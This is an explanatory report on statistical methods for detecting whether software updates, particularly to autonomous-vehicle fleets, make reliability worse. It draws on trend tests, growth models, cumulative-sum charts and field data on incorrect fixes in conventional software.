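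More driving corrects the impression only slowly. The new version has a 37% chance (*e*^(−1)) of driving a million miles without a severe failure. Even if it has one, that isn't conclusive, because the old version had about a 10% chance of at least one over the same distance.

Whether the update did more harm than good depends on how much worse a severe failure is than a minor one. If one severe failure counts as *w* minor ones, the old version's total harm is 100 + 0.1*w* per million miles and the new version's is 50 + *w*. The new version is worse if *w* is greater than about 56. Most people would consider running a red light much worse than 56 needless stops, but counting failures without weighting them is the same as setting *w* to 1.

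Minor events also make up much of the real record. Waymo reports that 41% of its collisions in the federal crash data involved a change in velocity of less than 1 mph. An update could prevent enough of these collisions to lower the total while making high-speed crashes more common.

Counting severe failures separately avoids this problem but requires a great deal of driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) used 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel. It was, by its own account, the first retrospective assessment of such a service to draw statistical conclusions about more serious crash outcomes. A software version that is on the road for a few weeks is unlikely to cover nearly that distance. Zhao and colleagues note that accident logs are too sparse to fit a trend with a growth model, which is one reason analysts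 use disengagements, which are more frequent but a misleading measure of safety.

### A shift to easier roads

The failure rate also depends on where the cars drive. Suppose an update makes the cars worse on both city streets and freeways, while the operator moves most of the driving from the city to the freeway:

| Failures per million miles | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 12 |
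| Freeway | 2 | 3 |
| Overall, with 80% of miles in the city | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| Overall, with 20% of miles in the city | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The operator sees the overall rate fall 43%, from 8.4 to 4.8 failures per million miles, but the move to freeways accounts for the whole drop. On the new mix of roads, the old version would have failed 3.6 times per million miles, so the update raised the rate by a third. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

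An operator who logs miles by version and road type can produce the whole table and see the problem. But if the update is what first allows the cars onto freeways, the old version has no freeway record, and only the city figures can show that the software got worse.

Crash rates differ enough between cities to affect the overall trend. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) covers 648 reported crashes over an estimated 116 million driverless miles in four cities. Its figures imply about 7.0 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.9 in Phoenix. If those rates held, moving a tenth of all miles from San Francisco to Phoenix would lower the overall rate by about 7% without any change to the software. The city rates are rough because the paper divides the mileage between cities by their shares of Waymo's past driving,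 which probably underestimates the mileage of newer services.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates a similar effect inside a program whose code doesn't change. The example has a common section of code followed by two branches of equal length, and it assumes that a fault is equally likely in any line. If testing sends 30% of runs down one branch and 70% down the other, and all later use takes the better-tested branch, the worst-case bound on the failure rate falls by 19%. If testing instead splits the runs 99 to 1 and later use splits them evenly, the bound rises about 17-fold, because faults in the less-tested branch had little chance to show up during testing.

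A change in use can also make good software look worse. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a system that engineers first test at low temperatures, where they find and fix some failure modes. If the next test is at high temperatures, measured reliability may fall even though the design has improved. In field data from a commercial teleswitch, Bishop found that reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use. He suggests that the product may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point. According to Bishop, changes in use and faults introduced by corrections can both produce a "saw-tooth" pattern of failure rates, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

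### Too many releases to judge one at a time

If an operator releases a new version every two weeks and the fleet drives 500,000 miles in that time, a version that fails 5 times per million miles will have 2.5 failures on average. A version that fails twice as often will have 5. Chance can easily hide the difference, because the worse version has a 27% chance of 3 failures or fewer and the better one has a 24% chance of 4 or more.

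Combining versions is a natural way to get counts large enough to be useful. Suppose six versions last quarter each failed 7 times per million miles. This quarter, five versions fail 5 times per million miles and one fails 10 times. If every version covers the same mileage, the quarterly rate falls from 7 to 5.8, so the report shows a 17% improvement. The rate would still fall as long as the sixth version failed fewer than 17 times per million miles.

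Combining data from successive test phases is standard practice in growth modelling. The National Research Council says the main reason for doing this is greater statistical precision, and adds that a model can smooth out the randomness in individual results. Smoothing is sensible when the true failure rate changes gradually, but it also makes a real jump look smaller.

Published data are often too coarse to isolate the effect of one update. Waymo's disengagement data gave only monthly totals, so Zhao, Robu and colleagues had to place the events at random within each month, which would blur the effect of a mid-month release. The 2026 pricing paper separates its 648 crashes by software version, but it uses only three "canonical" versions over eleven months. Splitting the crashes by version, city and quarter gives up to 60 groups, with an average of 11 crashes each if all are in use. With so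 few crashes per group, a count of 8 or 14 could easily occur by chance.

### Fitting a trend across a bad update

The simulation studies closest to this problem did not test whether a falling failure rate can conceal a worse update. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, generated random flow graphs to represent programs and studied how errors in the operational profile affected the estimates. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, studied the same kind of error in a real software system whose faults they knew in advance. Sofer and Miller simulated 16 failure processes, 400 times each, but the failure rate was constant in one and fell in the other 15, so none included an update that made the software worse.

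The earlier fleet, whose failure rate fell unevenly from 10 to 3 per million miles over six versions and then jumped to 12 in version 7, can serve as a small test. Each version drives a million miles. The model is Duane's power-law curve, which the National Research Council describes as the standard choice in US defence acquisition. With *n* failures at mileages *t*₁, *t*₂, … and a total mileage of *T*, the usual estimates are

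*b* = *n* / [ln(*T*/*t*₁) + ln(*T*/*t*₂) + … + ln(*T*/*t*ₙ)]

current failure rate = *bn*/*T*

A value of *b* below 1 means reliability growth. If each version has exactly its expected number of failures, evenly spaced, the results are:

| Miles driven by version 7 | Its failures so far | Estimated *b* | Estimated current rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 5.2 |
| 250,000 | 3 | 0.83 | 5.6 |
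| 1,000,000 | 12 | 0.91 | 6.6 |

After a million miles the estimated rate is little more than half the true one, and the model still indicates reliability growth. Successive estimates do rise, which would usefully warn an analyst who compared them. But the fitted curve slopes downwards in all three rows, because the 39 failures from earlier versions outweigh the 12 from the current one. The model was also wrong before the update, though it erred on the cautious side. Its first estimate was 5.2, well above version 6's true rate of 3.

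Data can show reliability growth even when the software isn't changing. In Sofer and Miller's constant-rate case, every method they tried predicted too few future failures, by 5% to 13% on average. A likely reason is that the fitted curve can fall but not rise, so it shows a chance decline in failures as growth but a chance increase only as a flat line.

Jewell's *"Reliability Growth" as an Artifact of Renewal Testing* shows that a limited test period can create the same illusion. Suppose a program fails at random, once per 100 hours on average, and an analyst averages only the completed gaps between failures. Among 100-hour tests with at least one failure, the average is about 42 hours, because the end of the test cuts off the longer gaps. If an update then shortens the true mean to 80 hours and the next test lasts 500 hours, the measured average rises to about 79 hours, almost double, although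 the program is worse. Including the unfinished final gap in the total exposure removes most of this bias.

### When a large regression shows itself

When failures are frequent and visible, only small regressions can hide in these ways, because a large one soon causes a burst of failures. For example, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers 200,000 miles a day. If an update raises the rate of needless emergency stops from 5 to 50 per million miles, the daily count rises from about 1 to about 10, and the operator will probably notice within a day or two.

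However, the reply depends on someone recognising the failures. A car that passes cyclists too closely may cause no collision, complaint or alert. The conditions that trigger a failure also have to occur. An update released in June that makes the cars much worse in snow may have a flawless record until December, by which time the operator may have released a dozen more versions.

The reply is weakest for rare and severe failures, even if the regression is very large. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2013 US figure for human drivers of about 1.1 fatalities per 100 million miles. Suppose an update raises a fleet's rate of fatal crashes from 1 per billion miles to 1 per 100 million, so the cars go from about ten times safer than human drivers to about as safe. At 200,000 miles a day, the fleet needs 500 days to drive 100 million miles. If the operator replaces the version after two weeks, the fleet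 will have driven 2.8 million miles on it, and the chance of a fatal crash in that time is less than 3%.

The fault may well survive into later versions. If it does, the first death would come after about 35 further releases on average, and investigators would have to work out which release introduced the fault. Until then, the fleet's failure rate could keep falling as engineers corrected more common problems.

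According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that a fix has added no new fault is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. The rarer the failure an operator needs to rule out, the longer the run must be. For fatal crashes, it must be far longer than two weeks, so a fleet that gets a new version every two weeks never runs any version long enough.

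## How statistical methods notice a regression or a new failure mode

An operator that replaces its software every two weeks can still search its records for signs that a version made things worse. Tests on the whole record mostly detect the overall trend, so they can miss a change in the newest version. The operator can test that version's data separately, but two weeks of use usually produces very few failures to analyze.

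### Trend tests

The Laplace test, a standard check for a trend in failure data, compares the average position of the failures with the midpoint of the record. If the failure rate is constant, failures fall evenly on both sides of the midpoint, and under reliability growth they crowd towards the beginning. For *n* failures at mileages *S*₁ to *S*ₙ in a record of length *τ*, Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, gives the score

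*W* = [(*S*₁ − *τ*/2) + (*S*₂ − *τ*/2) + … + (*S*ₙ − *τ*/2)] / (*τ*√(*n*/12))

If the rate is constant, the denominator is the standard deviation of the sum, so *W* roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A constant rate would produce a score below about −1.64 only 5% of the time, so a score that low is evidence of growth at the 5% level.

Suppose five releases drive a million miles each and have 30, 18, 10, 4 and 8 failures. If each failure is placed at the middle of its release, the 70 failures' deviations from the midpoint of the five million miles add up to −58 million miles. The Laplace trend test divides this sum by 5 × √(70/12), or about 12.1 million miles, which gives a score of −4.8. A constant failure rate would produce a score that low less than once in a million records. This is very strong evidence of reliability growth, yet the observed failure rate doubled at the last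 release.

The result would have been the same if the last release had had 25 failures instead of 8. That is more than six times as many as the release before it, but the score would still be about −1.8. Lindqvist warns that the test is not a good one when the failure rate falls and later rises, because late failures offset early ones in the sum.

Cumulative plots are just as slow to show a regression. Tsang's *A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis* describes the Duane plot, which shows total exposure divided by total failures. In the example, this is about 65,000 miles per failure after four releases and 71,000 after five, so the plot is still rising. The paper also gives a formula for the failure rate in each period separately. By that measure, the distance between failures halved at the last release, from 250,000 miles to 125,000.

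The operator can judge the fifth release by comparing it directly with the fourth. If both had the same true rate, each of their 12 failures would be equally likely to belong to either release. The chance that 8 or more belong to the fifth would then be 794/4,096, a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.19, so the doubling could easily be chance. The *p*-value would have been below 0.05 only if the fifth release had had at least 12 failures, three times as many as the fourth.

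Comparing the fifth release with the trend gives a different answer. An exponential curve fitted to the first four releases forecasts about 2.7 failures for the fifth. Allowing for the uncertainty in the curve, the chance of 8 or more failures is about 4%. This is fair evidence that the fifth release did not continue the trend, but it isn't evidence that the release was worse than the fourth. The fourth may have had only 4 failures by chance, and the true failure rate may have stopped falling rather than risen.

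### Checks on a model's past predictions

An analyst can extend this kind of comparison to every forecast a growth model has made. Suppose a model predicts that the distance to the next failure has an exponential distribution with a mean of 200,000 miles, and the failure comes after 20,000. Under that forecast, the probability of a failure within 20,000 miles was 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 0.095. The analyst calculates this probability, called *u*, for each failure, using a forecast based only on earlier data. If the forecasts are right, the values of *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1.

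Zhao, Robu and colleagues display the values in a u-plot, which shows the fraction of values no greater than each *x*. Well-calibrated forecasts give a line close to the diagonal. If the model is too optimistic, the gaps tend to be shorter than predicted, so too many values are small and the line rises above the diagonal.

Suppose an update doubles the rate from 5 to 10 failures per million miles while the model behind a u-plot still predicts 5. Then 75% of the gaps between failures are shorter than the predicted median, instead of 50%, which puts the plotted line 0.25 above the diagonal at its middle. With *n* failures, chance alone lifts the line more than about 1.22/√*n* above the diagonal only 5% of the time. The expected lift reaches this threshold after about 24 failures.

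That calculation assumes the plot starts with the update. If the 24 failures come at the end of a record of 528, they lift the line by only about 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.05 for a record of that length. An operator who wants to catch bad updates with a u-plot has to start a new plot at each release.

The prequential ("predictive sequential") likelihood ratio compares how much probability two models assigned to what happened next. At each failure, the analyst divides the probability density that model A assigned to the observed time since the previous failure by the density that model B assigned to it, then multiplies the ratio into a running product. If the product keeps growing, A is the better predictor.

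The same calculation can test for a regression if A predicts a doubled rate and B an unchanged one. With rates of 10 and 5 per million miles, a gap of *t* million miles multiplies the product by

10*e*^(−10*t*) / 5*e*^(−5*t*) = 2*e*^(−5*t*)

A gap of 50,000 miles between failures multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.56, which favours a doubled failure rate, and a gap of 200,000 miles multiplies it by 0.74, which favours the original rate. If the rate has doubled, the ratio typically reaches about 7 after ten failures and nearly 50 after twenty.

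A u-plot can also be used to correct a model's forecasts, which is called recalibration. If 70% of past gaps were shorter than the model's predicted median, the analyst replaces its 50% with 70% in the next forecast and adjusts every other probability in the same way. *Software reliability prediction* recommends doing this routinely because it takes little computing and the corrected forecasts can go through the same checks as the originals. The work grew out of a finding that some growth models predict badly everywhere, while others vary in accuracy from one data set to the next. The paper advises running many models, recalibrating them all and using whichever has predicted best on the program at hand.

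But the correction comes entirely from earlier versions, so it may be wrong for the next one.

Experts disagree about how far this checking can go. Littlewood thought in 1996 that it usually yields accurate measures and shows when to trust them, but only for programs of quite modest reliability. The Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), a blog review of the research literature, concludes that nothing better than a worst-case model yet exists for the chance that a program fails in an hour of use. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model may forecast next week's frequent failures well and still be no use for estimating the low hourly failure rates that safety-critical systems need.

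### Cumulative-sum charts

A likelihood ratio that has run for years responds slowly to a regression, because a long good record drives it far down and new failures must first bring it back up. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by using the logarithm of the ratio as a score and never letting it fall below zero. In the example with rates of 5 and 10 failures per million miles, the score rises by ln 2, or 0.69, at each failure and falls by 0.5 every 100,000 miles. The chart signals a change when the score passes a chosen threshold.

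The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay. With a threshold of 4, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 40 million miles while the rate stays at 5 failures per million miles. If the rate doubles, the chart takes 1.7 million miles on average, or about 17 failures, to signal. A fleet that drives 500,000 miles per release would have received three more updates by then. Because the score carries over from one version to the next, the chart can still catch a fault that survives those updates.

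Long delays are common in this kind of monitoring. *Two tests for sequential detection of a change-point in a nonlinear model* (2012) simulated 10,000 series from a growth model in which the change came at the second new observation. With 25 earlier observations, the test placed the change at the 32nd in the median run. Raising the permitted false-alarm risk from 2.5% to 10% moved the median only to the 31st.

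Whoever sets up the chart must first specify the normal rate and the rate to guard against. If the rate rises from 5 to 7 instead of 10, the score gains 4.85 per million miles and loses 5, so it still tends to fall. A chart designed for a doubling is therefore slow to signal any increase below about 44%. *A series expansion formula of the scale matrix* (2021) offers a way to study this weakness, using the example of a change that follows the expected pattern with probability 1 − *ε* and a different one with probability *ε*.

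### Growth models with a change point

A cumulative-sum chart signals that the rate has changed but does not provide a new growth curve. Change-point models do, by fitting one curve up to a given moment and a different or rescaled one after it.

*The change of slope methodology in reliability growth analysis*, by the software vendor HBK, describes the simplest version, in which the analyst splits the record at a major design change and fits a separate power-law curve to each part. The old version then no longer influences the new estimate, but the second curve has no data on release day.

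Inoue and Yamada (2015), in *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, keep the old curve but change the speed at which the program moves along it. If *m*(*t*) is the expected number of faults found by time *t* and the change comes at time *τ*, the expected number after the change is

*m*(*τ* + (*t* − *τ*)/*α*)

With *α* = 0.25, one day of testing after the change counts as four days before it. In one example, testers found 39 faults in a Windows program in 21 days. The estimated *α* was 0.2516, so faults began to appear about four times as fast after day 17. The project had changed its tester and added staff that day, and the program itself had not suddenly become worse.

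*Software reliability growth model with change-point and environmental function* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2006) also attributes the change to testing. Its model assumes that programmers remove each fault at once and add no new ones, so the total number of faults stays fixed and only the rate at which testers find them can change. If an update adds faults, failures become more frequent, but the model can represent this only as testers finding faults faster. Its forecast would then be too optimistic, because the remaining faults would appear to be running out quickly.

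Both models take the date of the change as known. This is reasonable for an operator that has records of its release dates, but a fault that shows up only in snow may not raise the failure rate until months after the release. If the date is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it too. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains that the likelihood is then generally not a smooth function of the change date, which breaks a condition of the standard theory. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the biggest jump will find large jumps even in pure noise, so the usual 5% threshold is too lenient.

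### What it costs to detect a doubling

The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes the usual way to plan a test for reduced reliability. The tester chooses an acceptable mean life and a shorter, unacceptable one, then sets the risks of rejecting a good system and of accepting a bad one.

For two software versions with equal mileage, suppose the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If the rates are equal, each failure has a 1/2 chance of belonging to the new version, and if the new version fails twice as often, the chance is 2/3. In general, if an increase makes that chance *p*, the number of failures needed from both versions together is about

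*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for the 5% and 80% requirements. For *p* = 2/3 the result is about 54 failures, of which 18 would come from the old version and 36 from the new one.

To convert this into miles, divide the old version's expected failures by its failure rate. The table does so for a fairly frequent failure, at 5 per million miles, and for fatal crashes at the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles that Zhao, Robu and colleagues use:

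| New rate as a multiple of the old | Failures needed in all | Miles per version, frequent failure | Miles per version, fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 750 | 68 million | 31 billion |
| 1.5 | about 150 | 12 million | 5.6 billion |
| 2 | about 54 | 3.6 million | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | about 23 | 1.2 million | 530 million |

A fleet of 1,000 cars that covers 200,000 miles a day needs 18 days per version to detect a doubling in the rate of the frequent failure, and almost 23 years per version to detect a doubling in the rate of fatal crashes. Running both versions at once on different cars, as in a staged release, evens out differences in weather and traffic but does not reduce the number of failures required.

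A long record of the old version helps. If the operator already knows the old rate exactly, detecting a doubling of the frequent failure takes about 1.6 million miles on the new version instead of 3.6 million. That is still more than three times the 500,000 miles the fleet might drive between releases.

Testing every release makes false alarms more common. If an operator makes 26 releases a year and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that year is 74%, even if no update does any harm. Keeping the risk for the whole year to about 5% means allowing only 0.2% per release, which raises the number of failures required from 54 to about 120.

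Failures also tend to cluster, since one foggy week can cause many at once. Pan and colleagues estimated that the variance of Waymo's monthly disengagement counts was 2.03 times what it would be if the events were independent. For Pony AI, another driverless-car company, the ratio was almost 3. A ratio of 2 roughly doubles the number of failures needed to detect a given change. It would also shrink the Laplace score in the earlier example from −4.8 to about −3.4.

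Many versions will have no serious failures. The simplest reliability estimate, which the National Research Council calls the Nelson model, uses the share of test runs that fail, so a program with no failures gets a reliability of 100%. The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. With a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no failures in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*), which equals 5% when *rn* is almost exactly 3. After *n* miles without a failure, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

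A million miles without a failure support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per million miles. Claiming a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues quote this figure from a study by the research institute RAND. If a version drives 2.8 million miles in two weeks without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatality rate is still about 100 times the human rate.

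Evidence against a version can arrive much sooner. At the human rate, the chance of a fatal crash within 2.8 million miles is only 3%, so a single death in the first two weeks would be evidence, at the 5% level, that the version is worse than human drivers. *Software reliability prediction* likewise says that past failures can show that an ultra-reliable system is not good enough, although they cannot establish that it is.

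### Why failures need classifying

All the methods so far use only the times or numbers of failures. Suppose an update fixes needless braking for plastic bags, which happened 5 times per million miles, but introduces a fault that sends cars into closed lanes equally often. The total failure rate is unchanged. If both kinds of failure occur at random, the combined failure times follow the same statistical pattern before and after the update, so no calculation on those times can reveal the difference.

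Failure times alone don't show what kind of failure occurred, so even a more sophisticated growth model could not detect a new failure mode from them. Given two identical lists of failure times, a model must return the same estimates, even if every failure on one list involves braking and the last three on the other involve entering a closed lane. Someone has to classify the failures before a model can distinguish the two lists.

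Even a few events can be informative. If a failure mode never appeared in 10 million miles with earlier versions, two occurrences in the new version's first million miles would suggest that the rate has changed. Under a constant rate, the chance that both would fall in that last million is (1/11)², or less than 1%. This figure overstates the evidence if the analyst chose the mode after seeing the data, because in a fleet with hundreds of rare failure modes, one will regularly appear for the first time even if the software never changes.

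Classifying failures also requires judgement. Engineers might record an entry into a closed freeway lane as a new failure mode or as another case of misreading traffic cones. Pan and colleagues list the lack of agreed failure definitions among the main obstacles to measuring the reliability of AI systems, and call for standard failure classifications with severity levels. They propose entering the classified failures in a reporting and corrective-action system, a long-established way to track each failure through to its repair.

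### Estimating the modes nobody has seen

To decide whether new failure modes are appearing unusually often after an update, the operator needs to know how often they would appear without one. Suppose the software runs unchanged for a million miles and has 50 failures in 20 modes. Twelve modes appear once, three appear twice, and the other five account for the remaining 32 failures.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the Good-Turing method to estimate the probability of meeting something not yet in a sample. For failures, it divides the number of modes seen only once by the exposure. Here, 12 modes were seen once in a million miles, which suggests that unseen modes will together cause about 12 failures per million miles.

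As in Miller's formula for programs with perfect fixes, a mode with rate *λ* contributes *λe*^(−*λT*) on average to the rate from unseen modes after *T* miles. The chance that it appears exactly once in those miles is *λTe*^(−*λT*), which is *T* times as large. This ratio holds for every mode, however rare, so the expected number of modes seen once is exactly *T* times the expected rate from unseen modes.

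The estimate is rough with numbers this small. Its standard error is about 4 failures per million miles, calculated as √(12 + 2 × 3)/*T*, where 3 is the number of modes seen twice. The estimate also depends on how engineers group failures into modes. If they treated every failure as its own mode, it would be 50 per million miles, and if they used five broad categories that had all appeared repeatedly, it would be zero.

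The Crow projection model, which the statistician Larry Crow developed for military testing, uses a similar quantity to forecast the effect of a batch of fixes. It fits a power-law curve to the mileages at which each mode first appeared. With *k* modes and a fitted exponent *b*, new modes appear at a rate of *kb*/*T* at the end of the test. If *b* is 0.6 for the 20 modes in the example, the rate is 12 per million miles, the same as the Good-Turing estimate.

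The model then estimates how much of the failure rate the fixes can remove. Of the 50 failures per million miles, about 12 come from modes that engineers have not seen and so cannot fix. The 20 known modes account for the other 38. If each fix removes 70% of its mode's failures, the batch removes about 26.6, and the projected rate is 23.4 per million miles. Applying the 70% to all 50 failures would give 15, which is too optimistic because it counts reductions in the unseen modes.

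Both estimates assume that the software has a fixed set of failure modes with constant rates. An update can break this assumption by changing the rates of existing modes or adding new ones. In Crow's model, a fix may be only partly effective, but it cannot create a mode or make an unseen one more frequent. If the batch of fixes adds a fault that causes 30 failures per million miles, the projection stays at 23.4, but the true rate is 53.4, slightly higher than before the fixes.

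The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way, and restarting it with only the new version's data helps little at first. After 100,000 miles, each failure mode seen exactly once adds 10 failures per million miles to the estimate, so a single event can change it greatly.

The old estimate is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. If unseen failure modes cause 12 failures per million miles, unchanged software should show about 1.2 new modes in its next 100,000 miles. Suppose the new version shows six. Unchanged software would have only about a 0.15% chance of showing six or more, or 0.6% if the old estimate was one standard error too low. The operator would have good reason to investigate, even if the overall failure rate had hardly changed.

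### Monitoring learned components

All of these methods can detect a problem only after failures occur. For ordinary code, the size of a change offers an earlier warning. The National Research Council cites research that predicted faults from a program's change history, in which large or recent changes to a module contributed most to the expected faults. This measure is hard to apply to a learned component, because retraining can alter millions of numerical weights at once, and the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how the car's behavior will change.

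Researchers have recently looked for other early signals in deployed AI. A 2026 review by Pan and colleagues distinguishes checks on a system's inputs from checks on its outputs. An input check compares incoming data with earlier data, often through embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent an image or a text. An output check counts events such as human overrides, cases where the system declines to act, and incidents weighted by severity.

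Input checks can respond within minutes because they don't have to wait for failures, but they are designed to detect changes in the world. If an update makes the cars drive worse on the same roads, the camera images stay the same and the check detects nothing. A check that uses the updated model's own embeddings can signal a large shift even after a harmless update, because retraining may change the embedding of every image. To isolate the effect of an update, the operator could run both versions on the same recorded drives and compare their decisions.

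Output checks relate more directly to safety, and driver overrides are usually more frequent than crashes. But an update may change how often drivers intervene without changing how safe the car is, for example by making the car's errors harder to notice.

Pan and colleagues recommend learning a score that separates normal from abnormal operation, calibrating it, and only then applying a sequential test such as a cumulative-sum chart. They warn that successive observations in a data stream depend on each other, which invalidates tests that treat them as interchangeable. A thousand camera frames from one foggy hour are closer to one observation of fog than to a thousand, so a test that counts them separately will give far too many false alarms.

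In some of the reviewed work, researchers try to predict the failure itself. They modelled how many turns a language model would last in a long conversation under adversarial pressure before first contradicting itself. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk, and the method could warn of a contradiction before it occurred. For AI agents, combining fixed rules with a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions can support quick rollback to an earlier version, but identifying the type and location of a fault from the logs remains difficult.

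As a direction for research, Pan and colleagues also propose growth models that include the software version as a variable, so that an analyst can compare the failure rate before and after a particular change. Even with such a model, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 54 failures if the mileage before and after the update is equal.

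## Field data from conventional software

When a reliability growth model allows for fixes that add faults, its users must supply the probability that a fix will add one. Published rates of bad fixes range from about 7% to about 25%, partly because researchers define a bad fix differently.

### How often fixes go wrong

Some of the highest rates of incorrect fixes come from operating systems. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, 39% of fixes were incorrect.

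If an update contains ten such fixes, each with an independent 14.8% chance of being incorrect, the chance that at least one is incorrect is 1 − 0.852¹⁰, or 80%. At 24.4% per fix, it is 94%. The update may still improve the system, because an incorrect fix sometimes leaves the old bug in place and the correct fixes can outweigh an incorrect one.

Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, counts only repairs that include new bugs and puts them at about 7% of repairs. *Zero Defect Software*, which argues against letting developers test and patch their own informally written code, says that 15% or more of these fixes lead to "deeper failures". Both figures are industry-wide, so the operating-system results deserve more weight.

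Repairing a bad fix can also go wrong. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* covers 1,579 regression bugs (bugs in which a change breaks a feature that used to work) from 57 Linux versions, and examines chains in which fixing one regression causes the next. If every fix had a 20% chance of causing another regression, one initial regression in 25 would lead to at least two more.

Researchers who study thousands of changes often use algorithms to trace each bug to the change that introduced it. When Rodríguez-Pérez, Serebrenik and colleagues tested four of these algorithms against bugs they had traced by hand, the share of true positives never exceeded 63%. They also found bugs that no change to the source code had introduced, so a failure that follows an update isn't always caused by the update.

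The rate of bad fixes probably varies with how a team works, as the overall error rate does. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes a project in which engineers checked about half of the product's functions by mathematical argument instead of debugging them. That half accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than 10% of the severe failures.

### The case for not installing every fix

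In the early 1980s, IBM customers could install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them any trouble. Suppose a fault would cause a particular customer *r* failures a year. The fix has a probability *p* of adding a new fault, which would cause *h* failures a year on average. Installing the fix reduces the customer's expected failures only if

*r* > *p* × *h*

If *p* = 7% and an added fault causes one failure every 20 years, the threshold is 0.0035 failures a year, or one about every 290 years. A customer who would run into the original fault less often than that is better off without the fix.

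Many fixes could fall below such a threshold. If 10,000 customers use a program and each would run into a certain fault once in 1,000 years, the fault still causes ten failures a year, which is reason enough for the vendor to write a fix. At IBM, most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults, which users found early in a product's life. Once a product had some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to install a fix only after the fault had caused trouble. Security faults are different because attackers look for the rare inputs that trigger them.

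A fleet operator faces the same choice when deciding what to put in an update. An update might have 3 fixes for frequent faults and 40 for very rare ones. If 7% of fixes introduce a new fault, installing all 43 adds about three new faults on average, while installing only the 3 fixes for frequent faults adds about 0.2.

### Growth within a release and across releases

Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, followed four software releases at Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed continuous service. He counted only the more severe defects and rescaled the data for confidentiality, setting release 1 to 100 defects in 10,000 hours of testing:

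| Release | Test hours | Defects found in testing | Defects found in the first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 34 |
| 2 | 10,272 | 120 | 8 |
| 3 | 5,053 | 61 | 20 |
| 4 | 11,305 | 42 | 9 |

Reliability grew within every release. In release 1, for example, testers found 27 defects in the first 1,430 hours and only 2 in the last 1,436.

The data show less clearly whether reliability grew from one release to the next. Testers found 10 defects per thousand hours in release 1, about 12 in releases 2 and 3, and fewer than 4 in release 4. But Wood added other groups' test hours to the total for release 4, which lowers its rate. Release 2 had only 8 defects in its first year, but very few customers used it, so the low count doesn't show that it was unusually good.

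New code in release 3 interrupted the reliability growth trend. Release 3 was release 2 with some added functions and performance improvements, and its testing began before testing of release 2 had ended. Just before testers received the new code, they were finding about 8 defects per thousand hours. In the first 715 hours of testing release 3, they found 18 per thousand hours. A growth model fitted to release 2 alone predicted 64 further defects. When Wood treated the two releases as one program that received new code partway through, the model predicted 33. Customers and Tandem staff found 28 in the first year.

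Wood also warns that testers are less likely to find defects introduced by repairs, because they usually retest a repair less thoroughly than they tested the original code. Some of the decline in defects found late in testing may therefore be due to weaker testing of the newest code.

Linux goes through a similar cycle. According to Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), which covers 53 releases, developers make most of their pre-release fixes in the first few days of work on a version. The number of fixes per day then falls roughly exponentially until the release. When work on the next version begins, the cycle starts again.

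The most detailed record across many releases concerns security. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* traced 140 vulnerabilities, or faults that an attacker could exploit, to the versions of the OpenBSD operating system that introduced them. The study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Reports of vulnerabilities in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A Musa-Okumoto growth model fitted these reports acceptably, and the estimated rate of reports fell from 0.051 to 0.024 a day.

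New code offset about half of this improvement. Over the first seven versions, each current for about six months, researchers and developers found 55 vulnerabilities in the original code and 18 in later code. Over the last seven versions, they found 29 in the original code and 31 in later code. The count for the original code fell by 47%, but the total fell by only 18%, from 73 to 60. A forecast of the whole system's security based only on the trend in the original code would have been much too optimistic.

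Nor did the new code improve steadily from version to version:

| Version | Lines added or changed (millions) | Vulnerabilities reported within four years | Vulnerabilities per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (original code) | 10.14 | 59 | 5.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 9 | 21.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 | 4 | 14.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.05 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 2.7 | 0.77 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
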